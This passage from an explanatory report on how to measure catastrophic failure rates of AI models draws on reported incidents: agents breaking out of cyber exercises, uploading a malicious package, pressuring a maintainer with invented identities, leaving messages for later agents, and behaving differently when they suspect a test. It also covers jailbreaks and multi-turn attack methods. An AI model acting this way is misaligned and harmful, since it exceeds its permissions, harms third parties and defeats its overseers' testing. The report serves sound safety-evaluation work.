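The "recognised" rule seems fairer to the model, but it needs evidence that is hard to get. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In the three incidents that Anthropic analysed in depth, the models' written reasoning differed greatly.

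Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

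If an assessor counted an opening only when the model wrote that its act would have real effects, both the numerator and the denominator would omit the Mythos 5 attack, the incident that concerns Anthropic most. Anthropic at first accepted the models' statements about simulation, but later said it should not have made such strong claims based on them.

To test recognition more directly, its later experiments showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual tool calls without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to take these results as signs of a real system. The researchers also restarted the model from points in the original transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what the model did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case the model stopped.

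The absence of any mention of an opening in a model's written reasoning is also weak evidence that the model missed it. In a separate study of cheating in cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it examined attempted out-of-scope actions, often without reasoning about them in writing. A developer can run detailed experiments on four incidents, but to apply the "recognised" rule consistently, it would need similar evidence for every opening where nothing happened.

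The "useful" rule is easiest to apply when the tester writes the task. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, so that breaking the rules would always help. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In real use, the assessor has to infer what else the model might be pursuing. If a model had a goal nobody knew about, the assessor would leave out the openings that served it, and those might be the most dangerous.

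Even the "possible" rule is hard to apply to old records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run per 23,500 transcripts. It had missed some transcripts with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many, and found no other case as severe, so the total was seven runs, or 1 per 69 million transcripts. The larger set included logs from training and from subagents, so a transcript is not always a whole episode.

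The "possible" rule is the best of the three for a published claim, since outsiders can check it and it never excludes a failure because of what the model believed. The "useful" rule is better for designing tests because it directs testers to the situations where failures are most likely.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI has published some of the best real counts of agents exceeding their permissions. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing seven models in July 2026 on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

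In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs | Actions |
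|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 19 |

The overall 8.2% is the rate across AISI's mix of models, and no single model in the table had that rate. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 actions per run. That is not the probability that a run contains at least one action, because some runs contained several.

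Even the ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. AISI reset the agents between runs, but the messages stayed online, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as "not separate incidents" and traces most of them to one sustained line of activity by one agent. A count of failures could therefore be 19, 10 or a handful. Anyone who reports an episode count should say whether the agent's surroundings were also reset between episodes.

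Under the "possible" rule, all 122 runs contained an opportunity, because the internet was on throughout. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world, so nobody can calculate a rate under the "recognised" rule. The "useful" rule would certainly include several runs in which a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But some agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

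The probability also depends on how failure is defined. OpenAI notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI counted actions beyond its intended boundary as failures, though the agents had to infer part of that boundary. This ambiguity should matter less for a catastrophic act, since no reasonable reading of a software task permits causing a blackout.

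The denominator must exclude episodes in which the agent had no opportunity to commit the act. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that AISI later ran each of these two models 12 times on a new range with the internet off, so the agents could not attack anyone on the live internet. Adding these 24 runs to the original 122 would lower the overall rate from 8.2% to 6.8%, without any evidence that agents had become more careful.

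### Attack rates in simulation

On 28 September, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that other people will install. AISI tested Astra before its release, again with the cyber filters off, and the attacks reached only simulated targets. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to put only the listed, local systems in scope.

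These percentages are not directly comparable with those from July. In July, AISI counted unsanctioned actions, including attempts that people blocked, whereas the September figures cover completed attacks. A low rate of completed attacks can reflect a lack of skill as well as restraint.

In these simulations, Astra sometimes carried out a long and deceptive attack that nobody requested, and it did so more often than the two older models. AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. Every run gave the model an opening to attack, so Astra's 29.2% attack rate is closer to a rate per opportunity than to a rate per ordinary session. If one ordinary session in 10,000 contained a similar opening and the model behaved the same way there, it would attack in about 1 in 34,000 sessions, before allowing for the filters OpenAI uses in its public service.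 Nobody has measured how often such openings arise. AISI names as its main limitation that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them.

Anthropic similarly argues that the behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. This is plausible, since the agents were already attacking something when they went too far, but a search of test and training transcripts cannot confirm it for customers' work.

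The opportunities a test gives models to misbehave can change which model looks safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's simulations, Astra's attack rate was more than four times Sol's. These results can both be correct, because the testers counted different failures and gave the models different opportunities. OpenAI's comparison is more relevant to someone who plans to use Astra for routine coding, and AISI's to someone who plans to give it hacking tools.

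### Seven hundred failures or one

When many agents work together, the number of failures depends on whether the assessor counts agents or events. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

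If each agent's run is an episode, about 58% of the episodes were failures. If the whole evaluation is one episode, it contained one failure, which affected one company. The count of agents is relevant to studying how readily a model joins an attack already under way. Estimating how often attacks start requires the count of events, because the agents exchanged messages and did not decide independently. Reporting only "one incident" hides how many agents took part, while reporting "700 failures" wrongly suggests 700 separate attacks.

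### How long an episode lasts

A rate per episode also has to be reported with the episode length. The agent in the invented example caused one blackout in 2 million actions, which were divided into episodes of 200, so its failure rate was 1 in 10,000 episodes. If its behaviour and the number of blackouts stayed the same, the rate would fall to 1 in 100,000 with episodes of 20 actions and rise to 1 in 5,000 with episodes of 400.

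Frequently resetting an agent might also reduce the real risk by interrupting plans that take many steps. To check, the company should compare the number of failures with more and less frequent resets over the same total amount of work.

Real episodes vary widely in length. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests with the internet off, the median run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If both models had the same failure rate per run, the faster one would fail nearly three times as often per hour. The Claude runs that Anthropic investigated each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A test that stopped every run after an hour might never reach the point where such an attack begins, so its results would not support a claim about day-long runs.

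Some agents have no natural episode. OpenAI's system card for Astra has an appendix on "dots", agents that stay on all the time. For such agents, a developer should state failures per hour or per month, along with how many opportunities for failure arise in that time.

### Why an average per action can mislead

An average failure rate per action is informative if failures occur at random, like faults in a machine, but nearly useless if the model fails only in particular circumstances. Imagine two agents that each take 2 million actions a year and cause a blackout once per 2 million actions on average. The faulty agent has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a blackout with every action. The selective agent always causes one when a certain combination of circumstances arises, which happens once a year on average, and only then.

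If their owners double the amount of routine work, the faulty agent will cause two blackouts a year on average. The selective agent will still cause one, so its average rate will fall to 1 in 4 million actions. If the dangerous circumstances become 100 times as common, the faulty agent will cause no more blackouts than before, while the selective agent will cause 100 a year. A test of a million routine actions would have about a 39% chance of exposing the faulty agent and no chance of exposing the selective one.

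Evidence from 2026 suggests that current models are at least partly selective. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Help Net Security describes how Astra, in AISI's simulations, often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In both cases, the model's behaviour depended on details of the situation that an average over all actions would hide.

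The outcome also depends partly on chance. Anthropic's internal research model stopped the attack in the original run, but continued it in most of the replays when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript. A single good outcome can therefore be luck. A developer can estimate the model's per-input failure probability by replaying the same opportunity many times, with the whole transcript up to that moment as the input. The estimate applies only to that opportunity, so the developer has to do this for many different opportunities before quoting a rate per opportunity.

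## Choosing the distribution of inputs

For a given unit, the failure rate depends on which inputs go into the average. The four main choices are all production traffic (everything real users send); only the traffic in which someone asks for the catastrophic act or an agent could commit it; hard cases picked by the developer; and inputs from an opponent who adapts to the model's refusals.

The table applies these choices to the chat model in the invented example. The first two rates come from that example. For the other two, suppose that the developer has written 500 hard prompts and the model gives catastrophic help on 100 of them, and that an expert who attacked the model for a week found an input that succeeds nine times in ten.

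| Distribution | Failures per query | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| All production traffic | 1 in 100 million | Forecasting how many failures a given amount of traffic will bring |
| Requests for catastrophic help | 1% | Describing how the model responds to the people who currently ask |
| Hard cases | 20% | Finding weaknesses and comparing versions |
| An adaptive opponent | 90% | Judging protection against a skilled and determined attacker |

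The same effect appears in much simpler systems. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if nine tenths of the test pictures show cats, and 86% if nine tenths show dogs. A tester can correct for this by measuring accuracy on cats and dogs separately and weighting the two results by the actual ratio of cats to dogs, which gives 90.7% for Germany. Similarly, a developer can publish a refusal failure rate for each kind of request, so that readers can weight the rates by their own mix of requests. This works only if requests of each kind are about as difficult in the test as in use.

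The underlying difficulty is that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies the event. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem* and usually treat it as a problem for frequentists, who define probability as relative frequency. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by presenting a figure as expert judgement.

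Suppose someone asks the model in Portuguese for help making a nerve agent. This input is a query, a request for catastrophic help, a chemistry question and a message in Portuguese, and the model may have a different failure rate for each of these classes. A tester can partly avoid choosing among them by sending the exact request thousands of times and measuring its per-input failure probability. But this doesn't give a probability for a request nobody has seen yet. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. If that is right, a developer can forecast a year's failures more reliably than what will happen with one particular attacker.

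### How harmless traffic lowers the rate

If the model never fails on harmless queries, as in the example, the failure rate over all traffic is a product of two factors:

failures per query = dangerous requests per query × failures per dangerous request

In the example, this is 1/1,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,000. Only the second factor describes how the model responds to requests for catastrophic help. The first depends on who uses the service and why. Because it is so small, even a model that never refused would fail on only one query in a million.

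Suppose the company builds the model into a search engine, and traffic grows from 1 billion to 10 billion queries a year while attackers still send 1,000 dangerous requests. The model still fails ten times a year, but the rate falls to 1 in a billion queries. If a bad update also raises its compliance with dangerous requests from 1% to 5%, it will fail 50 times a year, a rate of 1 in 200 million. Someone tracking only failures per query would see half the original rate, even though the number of failures had risen fivefold.

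Much of this extra traffic gives the model no chance to fail. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models. In 3% of them, the user's only message was just a greeting. A reply to "hello" that contains no weapons advice is not evidence that the model would refuse to give such advice, but each greeting still adds one to the denominator.

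The rate over all traffic is still useful for forecasting if the developer also publishes the number of queries. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures, which is ten in the original example. To compare models or years, the developer should report the rate and the number of queries separately.

### Rare requests and hard cases

To measure failures per dangerous request, a developer has to find the dangerous requests, which is difficult when only one query in a million is dangerous. Suppose a detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless queries. Out of a billion queries, it would flag 990 dangerous requests and about a million harmless ones. If the model fails on 1% of dangerous requests, its failure rate on the flagged queries would be about 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the true rate.

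People could check the flagged queries and remove the false alarms, but that wouldn't recover the ten requests that the detector missed. In practice, those might be the best disguised, and so the ones the model was most likely to answer. The rate also depends on the definition of "dangerous". If the developer also counted 9,000 questions from students about how nerve agents work, all of which the model handled safely, the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

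OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives real figures for a different kind of rare conversation, in which users may be in a mental health crisis. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure is seven times the second because one such message is enough for a user to be counted, and most people who send one also send many messages about other things. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially, because small differences in how it measures such rare events have a large effect.

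OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas. The table compares those scores with the company's estimates for real traffic. Both reduction columns show the drop in responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards, and the test reductions are calculated from the scores.

| Area | Test score, earlier GPT-5 | Test score, updated GPT-5 | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
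|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, and says the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The updated model's 8% failure rate therefore comes from unusually difficult conversations, whereas the 0.01% of messages includes all those with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because the two figures refer to different sets of inputs, multiplying them does not show that one message in 125,000 gets a poor response.

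Hard cases are still the best way to find weaknesses. Zhao compares the two purposes of testing to driving lessons and the driving test. In lessons, an instructor makes the learner repeat the most difficult manoeuvres, while in the test, the examiner follows a set protocol under conditions meant to resemble everyday driving. A learner who stalls on half the hill starts in a lesson devoted to them won't stall on half of all journeys. Similarly, a developer can use a 20% failure rate on hard prompts to decide where to direct its work, but the rate in use may be far lower.

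### Simulating a deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method for estimating a model's failure rates over production traffic before its release. The researchers start with recent conversations between users and an older model. They pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts how often known kinds occur. After the release, the researchers apply the same measurements to real traffic to check their forecasts.

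They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The researchers compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, the rate of a category of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16. These samples are small, but the results for individual categories show why hard prompts can mislead.

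| Category | Failures on hard prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Failures per 100,000 answers in real traffic, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 | 92.1 |

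On the hard prompts, help with non-violent crime fell to zero, while in real traffic it fell by only about a seventh. No model gave an extremist answer to any hard prompt, so those prompts could not show that the rate of such answers in real traffic had risen more than fivefold. GPT-5.4 failed more often on hard prompts about violence than on those about sexual content, although in real use failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence.

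The simulation compared less favourably with a very simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and its average error was no lower. Where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. A developer therefore gains most from the simulation when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a forecast matters most.

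OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the typical forecast error at a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live service. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error from changes in what users asked would be a factor of about 2.5.

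The main limitation for catastrophic failures is their rarity. Williams and colleagues say that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance of it appearing is about 10%.) OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In the invented example, a random sample of a million queries would contain about one request for catastrophic help and would have only a 1% chance of showing a failure.

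Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, an approach Zhao also recommends. In the example, the developer could have a new model answer each of last year's 1,000 dangerous requests ten times. If it failed in 100 of the 10,000 answers, the developer would multiply that 1% failure rate by the frequency of dangerous requests, one in a million. This takes far fewer answers than a random sample, but it can't reveal attacks that only the new model's abilities make possible, because nobody attempted them in the old conversations.

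A sample of "production traffic" can also leave out some kinds of real use. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, API use, and users who don't let OpenAI improve its models with their data. These exclusions protect privacy or simplify the work, and may have little effect on estimates of common misbehaviour. But someone planning a catastrophic act has an obvious reason to use a temporary chat or opt out of sharing data, so the remaining traffic may contain unusually few attackers.

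### When a model can recognise a test

A refusal rate from a test applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated deployments as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests. The model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

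Suppose a model has one failure probability when it thinks it is in a test and another when it doesn't. If r is the share of inputs that it takes to be tests, then

measured failure rate = r × (failure rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate otherwise)

Suppose the model gives catastrophic help on 0.1% of dangerous requests when it suspects a test and on 1% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 99% of test prompts, the measured failure rate will be about 0.11%. In real use, where it suspects a test 5.38% of the time, the rate will be about 0.95%, nearly nine times as high. More test prompts of the same kind would not reduce this error, because the model would suspect a test on those too.

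Nobody has measured the two failure rates for catastrophic requests, so the size of the error is unknown. The researchers also asked the copies to make their judgements, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an evaluation in 26.8% of samples from tests for *scheming* (covertly pursuing its own aims) and in 0.018% of samples from real traffic. The researchers also didn't include standard refusal tests among the traditional tests, and a model may refuse a blunt request for a weapon recipe whether or not it suspects a test.

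Tests could also overstate an agent's failure rate in ordinary use, if the agent recognises them as tests and is more willing to do harm when it believes nothing is real. During Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises, Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

The best remedy is to build tests from real material. OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests use prompts from production traffic and avoid the problem. A developer could build tests from past requests for catastrophic help, then check whether a detector can distinguish the test prompts from real ones. If the detector succeeds nearly every time, the developer should not present the test's refusal rate as an estimate for real use.

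### An opponent who adapts

The formula for failure on demand assumes that the frequency of each input stays the same whatever the model does. An attacker who reads the refusals and tries something else breaks that assumption, because the inputs then depend on the model's weaknesses. When the developer fixes one weakness, attackers move to another, so past requests predict future ones poorly.

Suppose that the failure rate in the example, about 1% on average, varies with the format of the request. The model fails on 0.8% of 990 ordinary requests and on 20% of ten requests in an unusual format that only one attacker knows. If that attacker publishes the format and everyone adopts it, the model will fail about 200 times the following year instead of ten, although nobody has changed the model. An attacker with ten attempts will have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

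The average is also a poor guide to the value of a fix. If the developer made the model as reliable on the unusual format as on ordinary requests, the average failure rate on last year's requests would fall only from 0.99% to 0.8%, while the failure rate that the best-informed attacker could achieve would fall from 20% to 0.8%.

For adaptive attackers, a developer therefore has to replace the average with a maximum:

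worst-case risk = the highest chance of success of any attacker in a stated class

The class of attackers takes the place of the reference distribution, and the developer has to describe it just as carefully. For example, the developer might claim that no attacker with an ordinary account, 40 hours to spend and knowledge of all published jailbreaks has more than a 5% chance of getting help with a catastrophic act. The developer also needs to specify whether attackers can see the model's reasoning, open new accounts after a ban, or use other models to write their prompts.

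The claim would be useless without limits on the class. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for any given language model, a large enough space of conversations contains one in which the model produces catastrophic output. An attacker with unlimited time would eventually find it, so the worst-case probability of catastrophic output would be 100% for every model.

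Testing can disprove a worst-case claim much more easily than it can prove one. An expert who finds an input that works 20% of the time proves that the maximum is at least 20%. If the expert finds nothing, another expert in the same class might still find an input that works.

A worst case can also exaggerate the overall risk, since most attackers are not the best in their class. A developer can instead divide attackers into types and assume the worst within each type. Suppose that 90 of the 100 attackers in the original example ask plainly, with a 9.6% chance of success each, and the other ten know the expert's input, which works nine times in ten. About 18 attackers would succeed on average. This figure depends on a guess about how many attackers belong to each type, but readers can see the guess and change it.

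### Certifying a stated distribution of conversations

Wang and colleagues developed a method, C3LLM, that gives statistical bounds on catastrophic answers over distributions of whole conversations. They began with 68 harmful goals from a standard test set, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write questions related to it but less harmful, and kept 100 of them. They then linked questions with similar meanings and defined several rules for drawing a conversation at random:

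- Under the random rule, each question is equally likely, and there is a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak to it.
- Under the path rule, each question is linked to the one before, and the last is close to the harmful goal. (A variant allows the path to end anywhere.)
- Under the adaptive rule, the next question is more likely to be closer to the goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused.

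For each goal and rule, they drew 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge whether any answer revealed the harmful information. They used the number of failures to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation drawn by that rule would contain such an answer. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across the cybercrime goals for four of the six models they tested.

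| Model | Random rule, with jailbreaks | Path rule, ending near the goal | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% | 54–81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0.1–11% | 0–7% |

The most dangerous rule differed between models. DeepSeek-R1 did worst with random questions and jailbreaks, while gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when the questions formed a sequence. Wang and colleagues found that models often refused a question on its own but answered it after other questions, even unrelated ones. A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only under the random rule could have reported an upper bound of 21%, barely above the lower bound under the other two rules.

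These bounds improve on a success rate from a fixed list of conversations because they apply to every conversation the rule could produce, weighted by its probability. But the guarantee covers only the error from drawing 50 conversations instead of all of them. It depends on the 100 questions for each goal, the rule for combining them, the model's version and settings, and GPT-4o's judgement. If GPT-4o mistakes useless chemistry for a working recipe, the interval will measure how often GPT-4o labels a response as a working recipe rather than how often the model provides one.

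With 50 conversations, the intervals are also wide. Even if a model never fails, the upper bound on its failure rate is 7.1%, far too high to support a claim of 99.99% refusal.

The adaptive rule doesn't turn the result into a worst-case guarantee either. It describes one simple attacker who picks from existing questions, follows fixed odds and cannot write a new prompt. The fixed rule produces a definite distribution of conversations, which the statistics require, whereas a human expert can change the rule halfway through. Wang and colleagues note that their method also works with more elaborate attackers, such as a second model that rewrites each question, as long as the attack has a definite distribution. A developer could certify the model against several such attackers and publish the worst result, which would give a lower limit on the risk from a class of attackers that includes them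 all.

### Agents whose work keeps changing

An operational profile is hardest to define for agents, and an open-ended agent may not have a usable one. A customer can give a general-purpose agent almost any task, each action changes the situations it faces next, and a new tool can create dangers that don't appear in earlier records.

Evidence from chat models supports part of this argument. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to its instructions may explain some of the variation. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced recent traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were still within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected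 to agents' work as for the others.

Zhao's answer is to assess reliability for specified users and conditions, and to reassess it when the service or its use changes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a format for reliability claims in which each claim specifies how much autonomy the agent has, where it operates, which classes of action it may take, which controls apply, how long the claim holds and what would void it. A claim about the software-maintenance agent in the earlier example could cover maintenance of named programs with a fixed set of tools for six months, and lapse immediately if the company gives the agent a new tool or access to another network.

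A bounded profile of this kind also makes realistic tests possible. Williams and colleagues simulated the work of coding agents inside OpenAI, using about 120,000 records of tasks done for its employees. A second model imitated the agents' tools, with access to the original records and a copy of the code from the time. When another model tried to tell the simulated work from the real work, it mistook simulated work for real work 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would have by guessing. This result is encouraging for agents that do similar work for one company, but it is little evidence about an agent that anyone can use for anything.

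Even within a bounded domain, nobody knows the profile exactly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* expresses it as a range that narrows as the usage log grows. If m of the M demands in the log belong to some group, the group's estimated frequency runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight the assessor gives to assumptions made before seeing the log. With s = 2, the maintenance agent's 20 episodes with dangerous credentials in 10,000 give a range of 0.20% to 0.22%. After a first month of 800 episodes without any such credentials, the range would have been 0% to 0.25%. These ranges reflect only the choice of starting assumptions. Sampling error is larger, and a 95% confidence interval for 20 episodes in 10,000 runs from about 0.12% to 0.31%.

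How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much the failure rate differs between groups. The study tested a system that reads safety information about chemicals, and assumed that 20% of the chemicals it would process were simple cases. Replacing the 20% with a range of 5% to 35% widened the estimated range for the system's failure probability from 3.6–6.2% to 2.9–6.7%. The change was modest because the system had a fairly low failure rate in both groups. With catastrophic acts, nearly all the risk comes from one rare group. If the developer underestimates how often that group occurs by a factor of ten, it will underestimate failures per episode by about the same factor.

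Zhao's answer is therefore convincing for an agent with a defined job and a good log, but much weaker for a general-purpose agent. Its developer can still measure failures per opportunity for several kinds of opportunity and publish each rate separately. Customers can then use their own logs to estimate how often each kind arises. Neither can estimate the risk from a kind of opportunity that nobody has thought to test.

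## Converting a figure into the risk of a whole deployment

*Deployment risk* is the probability of at least one failure over the whole horizon of a deployment. To calculate it, a developer needs the probability of failure per unit, p, and the number of units in the horizon, N. If failures are independent, the formula for best-of-k success applies, with units in place of attempts:

deployment risk = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

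The developer should also calculate the expected number of failures, N × p, which is the average over many deployments of the same kind. When p is small, the deployment risk is about 1 − e^(−N × p), so it depends almost entirely on the expected number.

| Expected failures | Deployment risk, if failures are independent |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

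As with best-of-k success, multiplying N by p gives a good approximation of the chance of at least one failure only while the result is small, up to about 0.1 expected failures. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model produces one harmful output a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

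The formula can also convert a target deployment risk into a maximum failure rate per request. The invented chat service receives 1,000 requests for catastrophic help a year. For its deployment risk to stay at 1%, the model can fail on only about 1 in 100,000 such requests.

These calculations rest on four assumptions:

- The developer knows N. If attackers send twice as many requests as the developer expected, the expected number of failures doubles.
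- The value of p holds for this deployment over its whole horizon. An update or a newly published jailbreak could change it halfway through.
- Every unit has the same p, or takes its input afresh from the same distribution.
- One failure makes another neither more nor less likely.

The expected number of failures needs only N and the average p. It stays correct even if failures come in clusters.

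### When failures have a shared cause

Independence is the hardest of these assumptions to defend, because all attackers face the same model and can share jailbreaks that work. A bad update can also weaken every refusal at once. The table shows three ways the invented service could fail on 1% of its 1,000 catastrophic requests. The expected number of failures is 10 in each case.

| How failures arise | Chance of any failure in the year | Average failures in a year that has any | Attackers helped per year, on average |
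|---|---|---|---|
| Each request has its own independent 1% chance of success | 99.996% | 10 | 9.6 |
| Each attacker has a 1% chance of holding a method that always works | 63% | 16 | 1 |
| There is a 1% chance that one flaw defeats every refusal | 1% | 1,000 | 1 |

With private methods, an attacker succeeds either on all ten attempts or on none. The model goes the year without a failure only if none of the 100 attackers has such a method, and the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. With a single flaw, the model has no failures in 99 years out of 100 and refuses none of the attempts in the remaining year.

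Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a developer publishes only "the model refuses 99% of catastrophic requests". Given only p and N, the deployment risk could be anywhere from p, if all failures happen together, to N × p (capped at 100%), if failures never coincide. Here that range is 1% to 100%. If the model failed on only 1 in 100,000 requests, the range would be 0.001% to 1%, and the independence formula would give 0.995%, almost the top of the range. When failures cluster, assuming independence therefore tends to overstate the chance of at least one failure but understates how many failures would occur in a bad year.

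Real deployments probably combine a shared flaw with scattered failures. If c is the chance of a flaw that defeats every refusal, and p is now the failure probability when there is no such flaw, then

deployment risk = c + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

With c at 1% and p at 1 in 100,000, deployment risk over 1,000 requests is 2.0%. Reducing p to 1 in a million lowers the risk to 1.1%, and reducing p further cannot bring it below 1%. At that point the developer gains more from looking for shared flaws than from raising the refusal rate on individual requests.

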